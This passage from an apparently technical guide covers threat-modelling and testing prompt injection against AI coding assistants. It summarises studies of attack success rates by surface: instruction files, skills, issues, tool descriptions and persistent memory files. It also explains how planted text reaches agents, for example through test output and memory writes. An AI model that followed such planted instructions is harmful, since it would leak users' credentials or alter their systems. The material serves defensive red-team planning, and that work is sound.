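For the GitHub issue attack, the threat model would list reasoning and tools as the surfaces, the boundary between agent and tool, and a single agent as the tested architecture. The violated properties would include confidentiality and "interaction and trust integrity", which is Baek and colleagues' term for an agent's ability to treat information according to its source and authority. STRIDE has no equally precise term for the property that fails when a model follows instructions in a stranger's issue.

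Separating boundaries from properties helps the team choose controls. Baek and colleagues compare two experiments in which the attack crossed the boundary between agents. In one, the attacker altered messages to change the agents' answers. In the other, a malicious agent extracted personal data from another agent. Authenticating messages might prevent the first attack, but the second calls for limits on what each agent may reveal. The four dimensions do not record the order of events, so the team would still have to write down the steps of each attack.

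To see which threats researchers had demonstrated, Baek and colleagues selected 22 studies that carried out at least one attack and published some of their code, prompts, data or test scripts. Most of this work concerned prompt injection, jailbreaks, memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Sixteen of the studies tested single agents and six tested groups of agents. Baek and colleagues found less on the manipulation of human oversight, governance failures, and compromises that persist across sessions.

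Published experiments therefore support the small team's rows about planted text better than its row about settings files. This gap is partly due to how the studies were selected, as Baek and colleagues warn. Only three of the 22 studies used an MCP environment, and the tests of Cursor and Codex with poisoned repository files are not among them. The Copilot flaw also showed that planted text can change a settings file in a real product, so the team should keep that row even though few of the selected studies cover it.

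Baek and colleagues also recommend reporting three levels of success separately: changing the model's response; changing the agent's goal, plan or chosen action; and causing a verified harmful change in a system. A study that shows only a changed response is weak evidence for a row about stolen credentials.

There is less evidence about controls than about attacks. Only seven of the 22 studies tested a defence, and Baek and colleagues caution that this number does not show how well the defences worked or whether the attackers adapted to them. For most of the team's rows, the team is therefore inferring from how the attack works that the control should stop it, and would have to test the control on its own setup to find out whether it does.

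## Choosing which attack surface to test

The small team's threat model has seven rows, and four developers are unlikely to have time to attack every entry point those rows cover. Attack-surface selection means deciding which entry points to test when effort is limited. The evaluator, who tests the system for its defenders, makes this choice before testing begins, and it largely determines what they can find.

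Attackers and evaluators choose attack surfaces for different purposes. An attacker needs only one working route, usually prefers an easy one, and often has to guess what the victim's assistant reads. An evaluator needs to know about many routes, including some that nobody has used yet. Evaluators can also read the assistant's logs and plant text where an outsider could not, such as directly in a private repository's instruction file. This access saves time, but an attack that works only with it is weak evidence that outsiders pose a danger.

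### Conartist's rule for finding candidates

Rong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conartist*, give a simple rule for drawing up a shortlist. They run a set of representative tasks with no attack present and record every resource the agent reads. The coverage of a resource *s* is the share of these benign runs in which the agent reads it:

f(s) = (benign runs in which the agent reads s) / (all benign runs)

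They keep *s* as a candidate if f(s) reaches a chosen threshold and an attacker can write to *s*.

Suppose a tester runs 20 ordinary tasks in a public repository and sets the coverage threshold at 0.25 (all numbers here are invented). The assistant reads the README in 12 runs, which gives the file a coverage of 0.6, and it stays on the list because outsiders can propose changes to it. A deployment script also passes the threshold, at 0.3, but the tester drops it because only the maintainers can edit it. The assistant reads an issue in nine runs, but a different one each time. Each issue therefore has a coverage of 0.05 and fails, although issues as a group have 0.45 and would pass. The tester has to group similar resources before counting, or the rule will exclude issues, which are the easiest place for a stranger to write.

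Rong and colleagues designed the rule for computer-using agents, which operate browsers and graphical interfaces as well as files and terminals. It needs an adjustment for coding assistants because it considers only resources that the agent accesses through a read operation, and the host usually loads tool descriptions and instruction files into the context without one. A tester who relied on the log of file reads and tool calls could miss these two entry points, which are present in nearly every session, so it is safer to add them by hand.

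The rule also doesn't rank the candidates. Rong and colleagues point out that coverage measures exposure, not the chance that an attack will succeed. The rule treats write access as a yes-or-no condition, so an issue, which an attacker can open with a free account, counts the same as a README, which an attacker can change only by getting a pull request accepted. A file that the assistant reads once a month, just before publishing a release, would probably fall below the threshold even though an attack there could do the most damage.

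### Where the payload is planted and where the assistant meets it

Ranking the candidate surfaces requires comparable success rates. Many studies test only one surface and define success in their own way, so AIShellJack's rate for rule files cannot be compared directly with another study's rate for tool descriptions. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) planted payloads in several kinds of location within one benchmark. The benchmark has 56 attack scenarios and 40 tasks for agents that work in a terminal, such as fixing bugs, setting up dependencies and writing documentation.

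In 26,220 runs without defences, 19 models had an average attack success rate of 19.6 per cent when a language model judged the runs and 15.4 per cent when fixed checks looked for evidence such as a changed credential file. Much of the difference comes from runs in which the agent began to follow the planted instruction but left no trace that the checks could detect. In a sample that people also labelled, the judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which they thought the agent had complied, so it was not especially quick to count an attack as successful.

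INFUSE records separately where the attacker plants a payload and how the agent encounters it. The attacker can use five kinds of location: file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. The agent can encounter the payload in 12 ways, including by reading a file, a log, an error message or something it generated earlier.

Recording both where an instruction was planted and where the assistant read it helps a tester see who could carry out the attack and where the host could intercept it. In the login test, for example, an outsider might contribute a file of sample data with an instruction hidden in it. The assistant never opens the file, but when the test fails, the test runner prints the data and the assistant reads the instruction as program output. A tester who recorded only the file might add a check to the assistant's file reader, which the instruction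 never passed through, while one who recorded only the program output would not know that an outside contributor could put text there.

Nguyen and colleagues say that these records make it possible to measure success by surface, but the paper reports results only by model, task, type of harm and agent program. Success was highest for a technical writing task, at 51.6 per cent, while the ten bug-fixing tasks had rates between 6.9 and 14.8 per cent. The bug-fixing rates resemble the low rate that Zhu and colleagues found when Codex was fixing bugs. However, the tasks in INFUSE also exposed different surfaces and so received different attacks. The results therefore don't show whether the type of task or the location of the text made the difference.

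### Do the attacks work in Claude Code and Codex CLI?

The main INFUSE experiment used Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple program that lets the model run one shell command per turn. Nguyen and colleagues then replayed some of the successful attacks in two commercial coding assistants, with the same model and task.

| Assistant | Model | Attacks replayed | Still succeeded | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
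| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 28.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude Code | GPT-4o-mini | 122 | 18.9% | 20.5% |
| Claude Code | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 98 | 35.7% | 62.2% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-4o-mini | 118 | 21.2% | 13.6% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5-Nano | 43 | 9.3% | 46.5% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.4 | 50 | 16.0% | 56.0% |

Overall, 102 of 456 attacks (22.4 per cent) succeeded again. Every attack in the sample had already worked once with the same model, so this figure is not the attack success rate of either assistant. The experiment also could not find attacks that fail in Mini-SWE-Agent but work in Claude Code.

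The fall from 100 to 22.4 per cent probably overstates how much protection the assistants add. Some attacks would presumably have failed on a second attempt in Mini-SWE-Agent too. GPT-4o-mini also completed few of its ordinary tasks in either assistant, so some attacks may have failed because the model could not use the assistant's tools well. Still, the results show that a tester should not use a success rate from one agent program in a ranking for another.

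### Five persistent surfaces in seven agent programs

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports results by surface. It mainly studies personal agents like OpenClaw, which keep instructions and memories in files and reload them in later sessions. Its benchmark covers five such surfaces: AGENTS.md (instructions), MEMORY.md (long-term memory), USER.md (the user's profile), SOUL.md (the agent's persona and limits) and installed skills.

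They divide a persistent attack into two stages and test each separately, with 30 cases per surface. The inject stage tests whether text in a web page or file can make the agent write a malicious instruction into one of these places. The trigger stage starts with the instruction already there and tests whether it causes harm during a later task.

AGENTS.md had the highest average success rate at the trigger stage, 50.9 per cent across five OpenClaw-style programs and three models. That average excludes Codex and Claude Code. The table includes them and gives the averages for each program, calculated from the published results for each model.

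| Program | AGENTS.md | MEMORY.md | USER.md | SOUL.md | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 77.8% | 64.4% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Nanobot | 85.6% | 67.8% | 62.2% | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| NemoClaw | 46.7% | 48.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 41.7% |
| SeClaw | 17.8% | 13.3% | 5.6% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| ZeroClaw | 26.7% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 31.1% | 42.2% |
| Codex | 63.3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 66.7% |
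| Claude Code | 13.3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 30.0% |

(NemoClaw's averages cover two models. Codex ran only GPT-5.4, and Claude Code ran only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used CLAUDE.md, its own instruction file.)

AGENTS.md was the most dangerous surface in three of the five OpenClaw-style programs. In ZeroClaw, skills ranked first and AGENTS.md fourth. Skills also had the higher rate in both coding assistants, but the lead in Codex was a single case out of 30. In Claude Code the lead was five cases, which could still be due to chance.

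At the inject stage, SOUL.md had the highest average, 42.7 per cent, and Li and colleagues suggest that developers should protect it better. The other three text files were within about two percentage points of it, so the evidence for singling it out is weak. Skills were clearly harder to plant, averaging about 28 per cent, because the agent had to find and install a whole package.

In both coding assistants, the order was different at this stage. In Claude Code, attackers' text reached CLAUDE.md in 43.3 per cent of cases and the skills folder in 10 per cent. The corresponding rates in Codex were 76.7 and 53.3 per cent. Which surface matters more therefore depends on where the attacker starts. An attacker who can write only on a web page has to get through both stages, but one who publishes a repository can put the instruction file there directly, so only the trigger rate applies.

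All these rates are higher than an unfiltered set of cases would give, especially for OpenClaw, because Li and colleagues kept only cases in which the attack succeeded in a trial run on OpenClaw with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. They generated the cases automatically, and after 1,500 samples, 20.1 per cent of the inject cases and 46.1 per cent of the trigger cases had qualified. The filter may also hide differences between surfaces. If attacks on one surface rarely work, the filter discards most of them, and the 30 cases that remain make that surface look as vulnerable as the others.

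### How the mix of scenarios changes the average

An overall success rate depends on how many scenarios the researchers write for each attack surface. In their July test of agent frameworks, Shaikh and Montaruli devoted 26 of the 45 scenarios to tool descriptions because all the frameworks pass descriptions to the model and because earlier studies had the most evidence about them. These 26 scenarios make up the "tool poisoning" row below.

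| Class | Scored runs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter binding | 208 | 51.9% |
| Tool poisoning | 5,359 | 27.2% |
| Confused deputy | 627 | 25.7% |
| Annotation injection | 206 | 24.3% |
| Long-context dilution | 207 | 24.2% |
| Streaming injection | 209 | 22.5% |
| Cross-phase persistence | 209 | 18.2% |
| Semantic shadowing | 208 | 13.9% |
| Cross-agent injection | 120 | 13.3% |
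| Memory poisoning | 1,025 | 11.5% |
| Notification injection | 209 | 10.0% |
| Dynamic registration | 209 | 3.8% |
| Authority spoofing | 210 | 3.3% |
| Unicode encoding | 209 | 0.0% |

Parameter binding concerns the arguments of a tool call. Long-context dilution surrounds an instruction with a lot of other text, and cross-phase persistence carries the instruction from one phase of the work to a later one.

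The overall rate of 22.9 per cent pools all 9,215 runs, so tool descriptions account for 58 per cent of it. If each of the 14 classes counted equally, the average would be about 17.8 per cent. If tool poisoning and parameter binding swapped run counts but kept their own rates, the pooled rate would be about 37 per cent, even though every model and framework would be just as safe as before.

None of these averages is correct in general. Equal weights would give authority spoofing as much influence as tool descriptions, which may be wrong for a team that connects a dozen MCP servers. A team can calculate a more useful average by weighting each class by how often its own assistant is exposed to it.

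The rates for individual classes also require caution. Twelve configurations and 18 models give at most 216 runs per scenario, so 11 of the 14 classes appear to have been tested with only one scenario each. Parameter binding may have ranked first because that entry point is weak, or because Shaikh and Montaruli happened to write a very persuasive payload for it.

A similar effect appears within INFUSE. To compare defences, Nguyen and colleagues selected 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, and used five of the models. Without any defence, the attack success rate on this selection was 58.2 per cent, almost three times the average for the full benchmark. The selection was reasonable, because testing a defence against attacks that already fail can't show whether it works. But 58.2 per cent would be a badly wrong estimate of the risk to an ordinary agent.

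### What no successes in 209 runs can show

The attack in the "Unicode encoding" row never succeeded. If the 209 runs were independent and typical of attacks of this kind, the data would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate of up to

1 − 0.05^(1/209) ≈ 1.4 per cent

But the runs were not independent, since they appear to repeat one payload across different models and frameworks. They are good evidence that this payload did not work in these configurations, but much weaker evidence that hidden-character attacks fail in general. Embrace The Red had already made one work against Copilot in 2025, though unreliably.

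A payload may also fail because the model can't decode it. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that current models may not decode text hidden in this way. A later model that decodes it better could be more vulnerable, even if it is no more likely to follow the instructions it decodes.

In *GreyZone*, a benchmark for automated security-testing services, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that a service may find no violation either because the agent resisted the attack or because the service never reached a weakness. They warn that a failed delivery or a timeout is not evidence of resistance. Shaikh and Montaruli, however, scored as resistant 250 runs that Pydantic AI had stopped before the model saw the payload.

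A tester can reduce this uncertainty by confirming from the log that the planted text entered the model's context, and by repeating the attack with the same instruction in plain, visible text. If the plain version works and the hidden one doesn't, hiding the text probably caused the failure. If neither works, the model may have rejected the instruction itself, and the tester can't tell whether hiding it mattered.

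A non-zero result can also mislead if the test does not use the attack surface it is named after. Shaikh and Montaruli tested four other classes, including streaming and notifications, only through tool descriptions, so at least 30 of their 45 scenarios in effect tested descriptions. A team that dropped notifications from its list after seeing 10 per cent beside "notification injection" would be relying on a test that never sent a malicious notification.

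### A ranking with invented numbers

A team can combine what it knows about each surface by multiplying four estimates:

score = chance of reading × chance of writing × chance of success × loss

The chance of writing is the probability that an attacker plants text in the attack surface during the next year. The chance of reading is the probability that the assistant then reads that text, and the chance of success is the probability that the text causes the harm once read. Loss is measured on a scale where 100 is the worst outcome the team can imagine. All the numbers below are invented to show the method.

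| Entry point | Read | Write | Success | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 80 | 2.0 |
| Skill | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 100 | 1.2 |
| Issue | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.9 |
| Tool description | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 60 | 0.6 |

The instruction file ranks first, although an outsider will probably never manage to change it. If the success rate for issues were 15 per cent instead of 5, their score would rise to 2.7, moving them from third place to first.

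Published results don't settle which estimate is better. Li and colleagues also tested attacks that planted text in emails, files and web pages and took effect in the same session. These succeeded in 16.7 per cent of cases in Claude Code and 23.3 per cent in Codex, but the models were older and the cases had passed the same filter. In Shaikh and Montaruli's test, the newest Anthropic models had attack success rates below 2 per cent, but that test covered a different surface.

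If the other estimates are unchanged, issues rank above the instruction file once their success rate exceeds 11.1 per cent (2.0 ÷ (0.40 × 0.90 × 50)). The team can test whether they are likely to reach that rate. If thirty varied attacks through issues all failed, the 95 per cent upper limit on the success rate would be about 9.5 per cent, just low enough to keep the instruction file ahead. If three succeeded, the order would still be uncertain. Running a short test like this is often a better use of the first day than debating the table at length.

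The team can get the chance of reading from its logs, as in Conartist's rule, and can test the chance of success. But it has little basis for choosing between 5 and 10 per cent as the chance that someone will alter an instruction file this year, and that choice alone would double the score, so scores that differ by less than a factor of two or three are better treated as ties.

### Should the highest score come first?

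The argument for starting with the highest-scoring surface has four premises.

1. The list includes all the entry points that matter.
2. The estimates are roughly right for the team's own assistant.
3. The order will stay much the same while the team tests and repairs the system.
4. Testing is most valuable where the expected loss is greatest.

If all four hold, the team should work down the list from the top. Each is open to objection.

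The list of attack surfaces may be incomplete, because teams usually take it from a published catalogue. Maloyan and Namiot's tree omits malicious skills, and INFUSE has no category for MCP tool descriptions because its agents have only a shell. Researchers also keep finding new routes. For example, Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 study of attacks through cloud logs. Ranking the surfaces won't reveal an omission, because a missing surface gets no score. Recording what the agent reads, as Conartist does, may turn up sources that no catalogue mentions.

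Attack success rates often differ between assistants, and even their order can change, as it did between OpenClaw and ZeroClaw. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran published attacks in Claude Code and Codex, using the same models in both. With Kimi-K2.6, attacks from the AgentHazard benchmark succeeded in 62.2 per cent of cases in Claude Code and 36.7 per cent in Codex. Attacks from the DTap benchmark succeeded in 36.7 per cent of cases in Claude Code and 58.2 per cent in Codex. Neither assistant was safer on both benchmarks, so a team could not correct a rate measured in another assistant just by adjusting it up or down for its own.

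The same problem arises when a vendor updates an assistant. Mao and colleagues point out that an old attack may stop working because the weakness is gone or because the attack no longer fits the updated assistant. They propose recording why each attack worked and which condition it needed. A tester can then check whether the condition still exists and, if it does, write a new attack for it.

The order is also likely to change, because attackers respond to defences. In ZeroClaw, for example, inject-stage attacks on the four text files succeeded on average in 2 to 9 per cent of cases, while those that installed a malicious skill succeeded in 44 per cent. An attacker who failed with the files would have a good reason to try a skill next. In the invented ranking, blocking outside changes to the instruction file could increase attackers' interest in skills, so the team should re-estimate the chance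 that an attacker will write to each surface after each repair. Closing the easiest route is still useful if the next one takes the attacker more resources.

The fourth premise wrongly equates the size of a risk with the value of testing it. Testing is most valuable where a plausible result would change what the team does. Suppose the team has already decided to require human approval for every change to its instruction file. Another demonstration that a malicious instruction file works would not change that decision, but a test of the approval step might, and so might a test of a lower-ranked surface that the team knows almost nothing about.

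The ranking still has some use despite these objections. A surface that strangers can write to and the assistant often reads is a sensible starting point for a team that has never tested anything. But the objections are a reason not to spend the whole budget in order of score.

### Keeping some effort for untested surfaces

Researchers tend to test attack surfaces that already have evidence. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote more scenarios for tool descriptions partly because others had studied them, and their results add to that evidence. If new teams also choose surfaces based on published rates, those without a published rate may stay untested for years.

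Automatic testing doesn't remove this tendency. Li and colleagues found that a language model generating attacks kept producing a few familiar combinations of method and harm, so they counted the combinations their collection already covered and directed the generator towards the others. Within the first 500 successful attacks, the generator had covered more than 95 of 108 possible combinations at the trigger stage and more than 65 at the inject stage. A small team can do something similar by listing its entry points and when each was last tested.

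The main objection to such a reserve is the time it takes. Most tests of neglected surfaces will probably find nothing, and a team that knows of a vulnerability should fix it before looking for others. But the reserve can be small. A team with ten days for testing might spend seven on the highest-scoring surfaces and three on the rest. This split is a judgement, since none of these studies measured which split works best. Three days would be enough to try a few obvious attacks on each neglected surface and check that the attack text reached the model.

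Part of the reserve could also go to testing controls that don't depend on the entry point. The team could place a fake credential in the sandbox, run a harmless script that tries to send it to an outside address, and see whether the network limits stop it. If the credential gets out, an attacker could steal a real one through any surface that can make the assistant run a command, including surfaces missing from the team's list.
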